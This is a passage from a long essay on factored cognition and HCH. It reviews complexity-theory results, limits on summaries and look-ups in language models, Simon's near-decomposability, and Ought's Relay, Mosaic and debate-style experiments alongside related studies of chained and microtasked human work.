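Dividing the problem this way takes an enormous number of workers. With 100 variables, each question splits into two at each of 100 levels, so the bottom level alone has $2^{100}$ workers, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. At a trillion answers a second, that level would take about 40 billion years. The memory required is small, though, because one machine could visit the branches in turn and store only the path from the top to its current position.

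These workers have a large advantage over those in Turing's relay because each can understand the question they receive (can the first player still win from here?) and see why the two sub-answers settle it. A very hard problem can therefore have small pieces that the people handling them understand, though in this case the pieces came from the rules of the game.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of analysis to HCH and several other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed a human who can solve exactly the problems in P, and a trained model that performs as well as its training could make it. His first proof for HCH used a chain of calls. Each worker receives the complete state of a Turing machine, including its tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state on. Workers can read the state as long as the tape is short enough,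 which again gives PSPACE.

Later that month, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) improved the result. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and a machine solving one may use a tape far too long for any worker to read. The new proof avoids passing the tape between workers. To work out what the machine is doing after step 5,000, for example, a worker asks what it was doing after step 4,999 and which symbols were on the neighbouring squares, then applies the machine's rule. A brief needs only a step number and a square number, which are fairly short to write down even when they are astronomically large.

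This is Christiano's reply to the wide-state argument taken as far as it will go: every worker recomputes whatever they need and nobody holds the state. The number of calls more than doubles with each step of the machine, so even 100 steps take more than $10^{38}$ calls. If workers could look up answers that others had already given, about 10,000 different questions would be enough. In amplification, the trained model is supposed to do that remembering. (If workers can also pass pointers, Hubinger shows that HCH can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all.)

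A commenter on the first post objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model would be the optimal one in the proofs, and safety arguments about the optimal model might not apply to real ones. Another reader took the complexity classes as an analogy, since they describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas a person has limited resources. This reader could solve small instances of a famously hard logic problem but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Treating the classes as an analogy seems right. The results show that a tree can in principle solve problems far beyond its workers' abilities, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a particular tree could design a particular bus network.

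Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything outside P. Whether P equals NP, a class between P and PSPACE, is also open, and Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that there are no good approaches to the question. Anthropic had just proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. If P and PSPACE are equal, the game tree is a very slow way of doing what one worker could do alone. Hubinger's second result doesn't have this problem, because EXP has been proved larger than P.

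### How much two workers have to tell each other

Communication complexity counts only the bits that workers exchange, not the time they spend thinking. Suppose two engineers are each designing half of a machine, and the halves share a row of $n/2$ switches. The first engineer knows which switches her half needs on, and the second knows which switches his half needs off. Each has one yes-or-no fact per switch, so together they hold $n$ facts. There is a conflict if some switch has to be both on and off. The first engineer sends the second one note, and he must then say whether there is a conflict.

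Her list could be any of $2^{n/2}$ lists. If the note has fewer than $n/2$ bits, there are fewer possible notes than possible lists, so two different lists must produce the same note. Those lists differ on at least one switch. Say that only one of them includes switch seven, and suppose the second engineer's half requires switch seven to be off and nothing else. One of the first engineer's lists conflicts with his half and the other doesn't, but he receives the same note in both cases, so he gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. A note that always works must therefore have at least $n/2$ bits, which makes it no shorter than the list itself. The number of bits still grows in proportion to $n$ if the engineers talk back and forth or accept an occasional error.

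Ought leaned towards messages of 400 characters, or 3,200 bits at eight bits per character. One such message is enough for this problem with up to 6,400 facts. With a million facts, the engineers would need 157 messages.

That isn't very many, and no single worker has to read them all. A coordinator could give each switch to a separate worker, who compares two facts and reports back. The bound applies to the total traffic between the two halves, however many people share the work, so it affects how much communication the task needs but doesn't make the task impossible. It also assumes the worst case, where every list is equally likely. If the first half of the machine follows a standard design with three exceptions, a one-line note is enough to describe it. Knowledge that really is wide state would have to be more like the patternless list, and it's hard to believe that everything an experienced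 engineer knows is like that.

### Summaries and look-ups

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, used the same kind of reasoning to explain why language models fail at some tasks that involve their whole input. A language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes about the early text can't depend on later text. If the input is cut in two at any point, information can cross the cut in two ways. The model can pass on a summary of at most $a$ bits, which it has to compute before processing what follows, and it can look up at most $b$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from the early text after processing the later text. Schnabel and colleagues allow unlimited computation on both sides of the cut. They call a problem easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if the requirement keeps growing as inputs get longer.

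A bounded worker is in a similar position. Their brief usually includes notes by someone who didn't know what would matter, and they may be able to look a few things up.

If the second engineer can look up entries in the original material, the engineers' problem takes only one bit of summary and one look-up, down from $n/2$ bits, because he knows his own list and can go straight to an entry that clashes with it. This suggests that access to the original material helps a worker much more than a longer summary does, and that pointers may matter more than the size of the brief.

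Some problems remain hard even so. Suppose the input is a list of numbers, and the question is whether the last one and some earlier one add up to a multiple of a given number. This is easy because the model can test each earlier number separately. If the sum must instead include *two* earlier numbers, the model can't judge any earlier number by itself. Schnabel and colleagues prove that $a$ times $b$ must then grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. This is a precise version of the difficulty with effects that appear only when three parts of a project change together.

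Another hard problem is deciding whether a chain of arrows leads from one point of a network to another. If each arrow means "a change here affects that", the problem is close to the definition of holistic understanding. For example, one might need to know whether moving the depot eventually alters the maintenance budget. For a network with $m$ arrows, one form of the bound requires either a summary that grows as fast as $m^{1/3}\log m$ bits or a number of look-ups that grows as fast as $m^{1/3}$. Schnabel and colleagues suspect the true requirement is higher.

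But a problem that is "hard" in this sense can still be easy in practice. Deciding whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros also counts as hard, because the running total takes more bits as the string gets longer. For a million digits it takes 20 bits, which fit on a scrap of paper. This kind of hardness matters less for workers who write things down than for the internal channels of a language model, which Schnabel and colleagues think can reliably carry only a small, constant amount of information.

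Language models also get around the limit by writing things down. When a model reasons step by step, it adds intermediate results to its own input and can look them up later. In the network problem, it might write that moving the depot affects the running times, then look for whatever the running times affect, and so on. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough of these steps, two bits of summary and three look-ups are sufficient for any problem a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be impractically large. In their tests, two reasoning models from 2025 did very well on the hard problems but wrote a very large number of tokens.

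### Erasing finished work

Step-by-step reasoning has a cost of its own, since everything the model writes stays in its context. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to clear up as they go. The model writes one marker when it starts a sub-task, another between the working and the answer, and a third when it has finished. The software then deletes the working and the markers. If $C$ is what was there before, $T$ the working and $A$ the answer, the rule is

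$$C\;T\;A \;\Rightarrow\; C\;A.$$

Sub-tasks can contain further sub-tasks, and the same rule applies to each.

Yang and colleagues prove that a model using this rule can simulate any computation that takes $t$ steps and $s$ units of memory. The model writes a number of tokens proportional to $t$, but its context never exceeds an amount proportional to $s$. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the context grows with $t$. They also tested the rule on the true-or-false game described above, where a single model works through the whole tree and keeps only the verdict from each finished branch. With ten variables, this reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649.

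The reduction was smaller for the related problem of finding out whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true, where the longest context fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507.

In both cases Yang and colleagues made the training examples by running known algorithms, so the models learned to carry out a procedure in which the right places to erase were already marked. A researcher has no such procedure and can't be sure what will be needed later. When a branch fails in the second problem, for example, modern programs work out why and keep the reason as a new constraint, because it often rules out other branches too. Much of their speed comes from this. A model that erases its working could put the constraint in its answer, but only if it identified the constraint as worth keeping. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) adds a separate memory to the erasing rule,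 though something still has to select what goes into it.

Long computations may need less memory than they seem to. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, includes a way to simulate $t$ steps of a one-tape Turing machine in memory that grows roughly as $t^{2/5}$. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would need about 63,000 squares of tape. A scientist's year of thought might likewise need much less memory than its length suggests, but simulations that save memory by recomputing intermediate results can take far longer than the original computation.

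### When catching up takes the whole shift

The size of the store of notes matters most when workers follow one another. In a hypothetical example, each worker has ten minutes, and the first spends seven of them reading the notes, which leaves three for new work. Every ten minutes of new work adds one minute of reading for later workers. The second worker therefore reads for 7.3 minutes and adds 2.7 minutes of new work, and the third adds 2.43. Each contribution is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the total never exceeds 30 minutes, however many workers take part.

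More generally, let $T$ be the time each worker has, and let $r$ be the reading time that each minute of new work creates. A chain that starts with a blank page can never do more than

$$\frac{T}{r}$$

minutes of new work in total. In the example this is $10/0.1$, or 100 minutes. By then the notes take ten minutes to read and the chain has stalled. A thousand workers would put in more than 166 hours between them and produce less than 100 minutes of new thinking.

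Giving each worker a 40-hour week raises the limit to 400 hours, and making the notes ten times as concise raises it tenfold. To remove the limit, workers have to delete as much from the notes as they add. If the notes always take seven minutes to read, each worker contributes three minutes, and a thousand workers contribute 50 hours. This works only if nobody later needs what was deleted.

The workers could also divide the notes into ten files and read only one each. Each file then has its own limit of 100 minutes, so the group can do 1,000 minutes of work, and can add more by opening new files. But this works only if each worker can do without the other nine files.

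### The two watchmakers

Whether the files can be kept apart depends on the structure of what people are working on. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex systems very often consist of parts that are themselves made of parts, and that this helps explain how such systems come to exist.

He told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies instead of one, but a phone call costs him only the small one in his hands. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches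 in every million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of ten of his assemblies. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. (The exact figure for his assumptions is nearer 2,000. His shortcut charges Hora five parts' work for each attempt, although most attempts run to the full ten.)

A deadline interrupts a bounded worker as these phone calls interrupt the watchmakers. The next worker can pick up any work that is in stable units when time runs out, but a half-formed arrangement in someone's head is lost. But Hora's watches divide so well because he designed them that way. The story begins after he has worked out that a watch can be built from ten-part units that hold together, and it leaves open whether someone who had seen only ten parts could have worked that out.

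Simon called the property that makes division work near-decomposability. A system has it when parts strongly affect others in their own group but groups affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with thin partitions inside each room and thicker walls between the rooms. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. In the short run, someone can study one room as if the others weren't there. In the long run, the other rooms matter only through their average temperatures, so a brief about them needs one number per room. Short briefs lose very little when a project has this structure. Simon didn't think near-decomposability made wholes trivial, and he allowed that someone who believes everything reduces in principle to its parts may still be a "pragmatic holist".

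A finished bus network may well be nearly decomposable, so that each depot can be run with only a few totals from the others. An unsolved research problem is different because its parts may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, it takes about 500. The dials are separate in both safes, so ten people could take one each, but dividing the work that way helps only if the dials click.

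In some research, people can check each step before the whole is finished. A mathematician can prove a lemma before knowing whether the theorem will follow, and a chemist can confirm one stage of a synthesis before trying the next. Choosing between research directions seems to allow far fewer such checks, since often the only sign that a direction was right is that the whole programme eventually worked. Most problems probably fall in between, and people may not know where until they've made a lot of progress.

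The neatness of textbooks is poor evidence that research problems can be divided. Simon suggested that important complex systems without a layered structure, if any exist, may largely escape our observation and understanding. Finished theories come from problems people managed to understand, and textbook authors rearrange even those so that students can learn them a chapter at a time.

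## Experiments in which people solved problems in short turns

Christiano had hoped for good demonstrations of divided thinking within a year or two, and Ought was the main group trying to produce them. Between 2018 and 2020, it had volunteers work on puzzles, reading-comprehension questions and arguments in pieces so small that nobody could take in the whole, with mostly poor results. Psychologists and software engineers have run similar experiments for other reasons. Some of their volunteers did much better, which helps to explain why Ought's did poorly.

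### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay from September to November 2018, with Owain Evans and others at Ought. Players took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing a program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes, and a window for code. After ten minutes the next player took over the notes and the code, and this continued until someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and the organisers expected the relay to be substantially slower.

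The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range that one person would have needed, so many chains stopped before anyone could have expected an answer. Only about 25 chains lasted longer than five turns.

Some of the chains went well. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, the players built quickly on each other's work and reached the answer. On another, thirteen attempts led to an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth of a unit, so the puzzle still counts as unsolved.

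The longest chain had 41 players. They had to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. A program can do this by building up numbers one digit at a time and recording which digits it has used. One line of the players' code failed to record the first digit. A program with this bug would miss 9,876,543,210, for example, because the 9 appears only at the start. The players made substantial progress on everything else, but the bug remained after the last turn, nearly seven hours into the chain.

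Those players could all see the whole program and could have corrected the line in seconds. But to recognise that it was wrong, a player had to understand the problem, the method and the code at the same time, and ten minutes was too short for that.

One player later described how the turns felt. Some began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and reading it took all ten minutes. The best turns began with a job that an earlier player had defined. In a problem about primes, for instance, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A player could write this test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

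Players also kept the notes readable by labelling their contributions in square brackets and striking out dead ends so the next person knew what to skip. On one problem they spent several turns tidying the document and listing next steps. A reader of the results suggested assigning a player every few turns to shorten the notes instead of writing code. That would directly address the time players spend catching up. But whoever shortens the notes has to guess what later players will need, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

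### Two readings of the same result

Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient at these problems than one person, though they hadn't rigorously compared the two. Players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber later said that the experiment hadn't been very informative about the larger question, because nobody could tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

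John Wentworth gave a much harsher account in 2022. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people constantly repeated work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that the volunteers had utterly failed to divide the problems, as anyone who had worked in a company should have expected. He thought turns lasted about five minutes but said he wasn't sure; they lasted ten. He also warned that he was being deliberately uncharitable.

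He goes too far if he means that work never accumulated, because it clearly did on Prize Strings. But if one person solved most of the four problems in one sitting, even the successes are poor evidence that people can divide this kind of work. Wentworth also remembers predicting, in the summer of 2019, that Ought's upcoming experiments would fail. Relay had ended by then, so either he meant the later experiments or he has the date wrong.

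Rohin Shah made a prediction before anyone had played. In a Facebook comment that he made public years later, he guessed that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than he would be alone on a puzzle about cubes. That came to over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He felt that they would never solve it unless one of them was an expert who could do the whole thing within ten minutes, but admitted that he might be missing clever strategies that players would develop over time. A 45-minute puzzle seemed much more feasible to him, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out a method alone, and leave instructions for the rest. Wentworth's informant described something very similar.

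Shah and Wentworth both expected Relay to fail, but Shah blames the failure mainly on the ten-minute turns. He says he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems, though he couldn't find a record of having said so at the time. If the notes take seven minutes to read, a ten-minute player has three minutes left for new work and a 30-minute player has 23, nearly eight times as much. So Relay's failure is good evidence against ten-minute turns on hour-long puzzles, but much weaker evidence against turns of half an hour or half a day. Ought didn't continue the experiment, so there is no Relay result for longer turns.

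### From answering questions to judging answers

Relay players could read everything earlier players had left. Ought also built an app called Mosaic, in which each volunteer saw only one question from a tree of questions. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Nearly all the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. These questions took at least six times as long when divided, so the volunteers finished only a few within the hour.

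Much of the difficulty was in organising people. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign questions, but this proved harder than expected, and software took over. Participants also needed to agree on habits, such as whether to spend all the time allotted to a question or hand some of it back. Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

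In March 2019 Ought stopped asking volunteers to produce answers and asked them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it, and if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there's no need for a tree to produce them again. Judging also suits machine learning better, because a model that can't imitate people exactly needs a training signal that shows which of its mistakes are worse. And trees that produced answers to interesting questions had turned out to be extremely large.

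In the new experiments, people played a game in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review and proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to deceive the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to decide which expert's reply was honest and could ask further questions. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

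By October 2019 more than 60 people were taking part, for over 150 hours a week in total, but Ought hadn't yet shown that the honest expert would reliably win. It had hoped that players would develop good ways of questioning as they tried to win, but many of their tricks worked only for this game and for music reviews. Ought's staff also struggled to come up with good strategies, and concluded that a few people needed to give this their full attention, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. Even skilled judges made careless mistakes, so several people would have to judge the same question and vote.

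The trees were still too large. One went on for more than two months without a decision at the top, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. After that, the two experts agreed to explore a single branch and conceded the rest to each other. This made the game shorter, but a judge's verdict depended on the honest expert choosing the right branch.

### Film reviews that no judge had read

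Ought's last published experiment of this kind, in January 2020, was simpler and more careful. A staff member read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. They then wrote an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold.

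Ought compared arguments of three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, the claim rested on several smaller claims, each with its own quotations, and different judges looked at different steps. A claim passed only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. In the results below, accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

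| Depth | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| 2 (claim, smaller claims and quotations) | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because judges accepted only two claims there, both true. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is tiny. Judges accepted 11 claims at each depth, of which two were false at depth 1 and one at depth 2. The tallies for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims, not 49. Ought doesn't claim a significant difference, and some judges at depth 2 had slightly more to read.

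A more serious problem is that Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after it had seen the data. At least four people judged each step, and their estimates can be turned into a yes or a no in many ways. The depth 2 figures come from a rule that passes a step if almost the lowest estimate for it is above 23%. An argument at this depth received about 32 judgments on average, and a single very low estimate was nearly enough to reject it. When each step instead needed a median estimate above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, precision to 60% and recall to 25%. Ought tried the whole range of possible rules and found that few gave good results.

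The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and most steps got an average estimate above 50% even when the claim was false. That probably explains why the best rule gave so much power to the most sceptical judge. It also makes 69% an unreliable forecast of how well the method would do on new reviews. Still, the experiment shows that judges who see only pieces can sometimes detect a bad argument, since people could only guess about the same claims at depth 0.

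### Evidence spread across a page

The mistakes are more useful than the averages. Ought studied them using a rule of intermediate strictness, under which nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed.

One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the activists "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant that they were immature adults, and anyone who read the whole review could tell, partly because one of them was a college graduate. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, such cases look like this:

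$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

The second expert had to answer with a quotation of at most 200 characters, but the context that changes the verdict might be spread over a 5,000-character review. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases no short quotation could convey that context.

The rule about quotations caused at least part of the trouble, although this looks like wide state. An expert allowed to use their own words could have written, in well under 200 characters, that the activists are adults and one has finished college. Ought proposed to let rebuttals be claims of this sort, with their own evidence. The tree could even have managed without an expert who had read everything, if twenty-five workers had each read 200 characters of the review and reported anything bearing on the activists' ages. This works because someone already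 knows to ask about age.

A paragraph from another review is harder to deal with. It describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the ending of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence conveys much about how good the film is. If 25 workers each checked a piece for praise, most could truthfully report finding none. Indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve wrongly rejected claims.

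This is a real case of an effect that belongs to the whole and is nearly invisible in the parts, but it is a very small one. The paragraph has about 750 characters, and most people could read the entire review in under four minutes. A Relay player would have had time to read it twice. The example shows that 200 characters is too few for judging tone. It makes it easier to believe that research contains similar effects too large to fit in a brief of ten or a hundred pages, but it doesn't show that.

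A third kind of failure, a gap in the evidence, is easy to mistake for the other two. One argument said that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims said that he emphasised its politics and that he was excited to see it spread. None of them said he was glad about the politics, and in fact he was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because missing evidence can't be quoted. Gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed. Everything the judge needed to spot the gap was on the screen, so the judge needed to read more carefully or see a rebuttal in plain words, rather than see more of the review.

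Those nine false claims matter for safety as well as ability. The case for isolating workers assumes that reaching a bad result takes at least one step that a careful person would reject. Under the middling rule, more than a third of the false claims passed with every step approved, in arguments of only about four steps.

### Untrained people, small trees, hard cases

Ought seems not to have published another experiment of this type, and a reader who later looked for one found none. It moved on to forecasting, and then to Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings. The move left the main question open, but it isn't strong evidence that Ought had given up on the idea, since Ought kept arguing for systems whose reasoning people can supervise step by step.

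Most of the people in these experiments had little practice at dividing problems. In Relay, most players worked on only a few puzzles, and Ought soon wanted a lasting team that could build up expertise. A defender of factored cognition can therefore attribute the volunteers' difficulties to inexperience. That is a fair reply to Relay but a weaker one to the later experiments, because Ought's own staff thought hard about strategy for months and still found dividing problems difficult.

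The trees were also small, and the texts were short enough for one person to read alone. Dividing the work was therefore almost bound to look bad, because the volunteers had to do all the coordination and gained nothing that a single reader couldn't have had. A large tree might be worth the extra work for a library of books, which nobody could read in time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees five levels deep to judge claims about whole collections of books. Nobody can infer from a two-level tree whether that would work, though the tree that ran for two months suggests why it would be hard to find out with people.

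Finally, Shah recalls, without being certain, that Ought deliberately concentrated on the hardest cases to find where the idea was weakest. Its methods fit that description. In Mosaic it introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the sub-questions that were obviously easy to divide and left the doubtful ones to the volunteers. The dishonest experts in the Pitchfork game were another way to find weak points. A high failure rate under these conditions is weak evidence about ordinary work. However, the tasks were hard only because they were awkward to divide. Answering a question about a record review is intellectually far easier than choosing a research programme.

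These experiments can't establish the impossibility reading, since it's always possible that a different procedure would have worked. They are better evidence for the efficiency reading, at least for people with only minutes to work and no practice. They provide little evidence about research taste, because every task had a right answer that somebody could look up or check.

### Passing knowledge down a chain

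Long before Relay, psychologists had passed material along chains of people to study how culture changes. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues used the method to test whether a group can improve a device that its members don't understand. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. The wheel rolled down a one-metre track, and each student had five tries at making it faster. The next student in the chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and the wheel's speed with each. Each weight had 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements, and a chain of five students could test 25 of them.

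On their last try, the first students in the 14 chains averaged about 124 metres an hour and the fifth students about 146. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. But the students' understanding did not improve along the chains. When Derex and colleagues showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, the first students got about 4.6 right and the fifth about 4.5.

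In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person, but this made no noticeable difference to the wheel's speed. The speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and whether the wheel is heavier on one side, and most theories covered one of these factors or neither. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six received one that mentioned both. Students who inherited half the theory came to understand that half better and the other half worse, apparently because they tried only wheels that fitted what they had been told.

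A longer brief can make a worker worse at noticing what its writer missed. In the wheel experiment, better understanding of one factor roughly offset worse understanding of the other because there were only two. Derex and colleagues think that with twenty factors, understanding one better would be unlikely to make up for misunderstanding the rest.

The group ended up with a nearly perfect wheel that none of its members could explain, which also seems to support the lost-purpose reading. But the students knew what the wheel was for and didn't choose arrangements at random, so they weren't quite human transistors. Olivier Morin, who took no part in the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding.

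Later work makes the original finding less secure. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the test with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster down the chain, but this time the written theories also improved across the first four people, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels weren't related to either wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that this test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them, which seems a reasonable objection. But everyone in Gothenburg passed on a theory, so the repeat can't show whether passing one on helps.

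Whichever side is right, every student saw the wheel's speed after each try. A student could keep a good arrangement without knowing why it was good, much as someone can open Simon's defective safe by listening for the clicks. Groups can probably make progress with very little understanding when feedback is this quick.

The most encouraging result for short-lived workers comes from an experiment with video games. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) describes how 80 people were put into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar games, with two lives in each, and had to work out the rules by playing. Afterwards they could edit the message they had inherited and pass it on, and they earned a bonus if the next player did well. On average, each new player in a chain won about one and a half more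 levels than the one before. In most games the chains reached the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives.

Much of this progress came from the messages players passed on. Their typical length grew from two sentences to six. Players who did well changed the messages more, while those who did badly often left them unchanged, so a chain could recover quickly after one weak player. In a few cases, a player failed the first level but passed on a message that the next player used to complete the whole game.

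Relay and the games both gave people a short turn and a shared document, yet Relay players often spent the turn reading, while the gamers learned about as fast as one long-lived player. The difference probably comes from what they had to pass on. Six sentences can hold most of what matters about a simple game (what kills you, what to collect, which blocks to push), and anyone can read them in half a minute and test them at once. A half-finished program with an unknown bug can't be summarized that briefly. Each gamer also played the whole game, so they had a view of the whole despite their short turns. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) applies the same design to AI agents.

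### When someone has already divided the work

Relay lacked a proper comparison with people working alone. Aghayi and LaToza (2022) made this comparison for a different kind of programming in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*. They asked 28 developers to build part of an online shop in four hours. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others formed two crowds of seven, in which each developer saw one function at a time and had up to 15 minutes to find a missing behaviour, write a test for it and write the code.

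A crowd made progress 5.76 times as fast as a lone developer, although each person in it was less productive by a factor of 1.3. Reviewers who didn't know who had written what found no significant difference in quality. Crowd members completed their first piece of work after 44 minutes on average, against 164 for lone developers, partly because the lone developers had to install and build the project themselves, while the crowds' software was ready to use.

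A factor of 1.3 is small compared with the sixfold delay in Mosaic, and 15-minute turns aren't much longer than ten-minute ones. The difference is that the crowds didn't have to work out how to divide the shop. The researchers had already described its nine main operations, and the crowd software gave each function a description containing everything a developer needed to know about it. Aghayi and LaToza didn't study how much effort that preparation takes, although the objection to factored cognition is about the preparation.

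Nobody seems to have repeated Relay or the film-review experiment with people since 2024, but related tests have continued. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) passes stories along chains in which people and AI systems plan, write, review and revise at separate stages. The Gothenburg wheel study was published in November 2024, although its participants took part in 2022.

The most realistic test is *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2024), which followed two company projects, a web application for a bus company and a chatbot. Seventeen professional engineers worked on small, self-contained specifications, held no meetings and never spoke to one another. They finished about 80% of the programming tasks within two hours each, and together completed 66 of the 72 specifications.

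In both projects, full-time staff who knew the whole system designed it and wrote the specifications before the work was divided. In the bus project, this took two weeks, and the divided work took five. The full-time staff also wrote 44% of the code in the bus project and 29% in the chatbot project, including parts that needed more knowledge of the system than a specification could give.

Some of the engineers said they were happy without an overview, but others missed it. One said that without knowing the system they couldn't "come up with ideas for improvements". Another would have tested the code with more realistic values if they had known what the application was for. The bus project could do without those suggestions because two other people had already decided what to build. A research group divided in the same way would still need someone to make that decision, and would rely on its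 members for the kind of idea that these engineers said they couldn't have.

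## Long texts written or read in pieces

The engineers on the bus project worked from specifications that other people had written, but many novelists couldn't write such a specification even for themselves. *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016) quotes Aldous Huxley on beginning a book, "I know very dimly when I start what's going to happen." If an author finds the plot by writing it, there is little to put in the briefs on the first day, and the plot may change after several people have already followed them.

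Dividing the work could damage some qualities of a long text and not others. A text is coherent if its facts agree, so that a character who dies in chapter 4 isn't alive in chapter 9. It has structure if the order of its parts serves a purpose, as when readers learn about a debt before they learn about the murder. It has a consistent voice if it reads as though one person wrote it. A repair manual depends heavily on coherence but hardly needs a consistent voice, so it is much easier to divide than a novel.

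### Articles that nobody edited

In 2016 Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur presented the Knowledge Accelerator, a system in which strangers write an article together and none of them sees the whole. The workers were hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Each job paid a dollar and took five to ten minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*. For a question such as how to unclog a bathtub drain, some workers looked for good web pages, while others extracted useful passages, grouped the passages by topic, or found pictures. In *The Knowledge Accelerator*, a commentary on the 2016 paper, Choudhary (2020) describes a further stage in which workers improved sections of the article without knowing the rest.

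*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes a machine-learning program that took the place of an editor. It sorted what the workers had found, assigned new jobs on that basis, and built up an outline. Workers named some categories and gave examples of each, the program used these to sort the rest, and workers then dealt with whatever it had sorted badly. The headings therefore came from the material. Kittur contrasted this with the usual practice, where a supervisor fixes the outline beforehand, often without knowing much about the subject.

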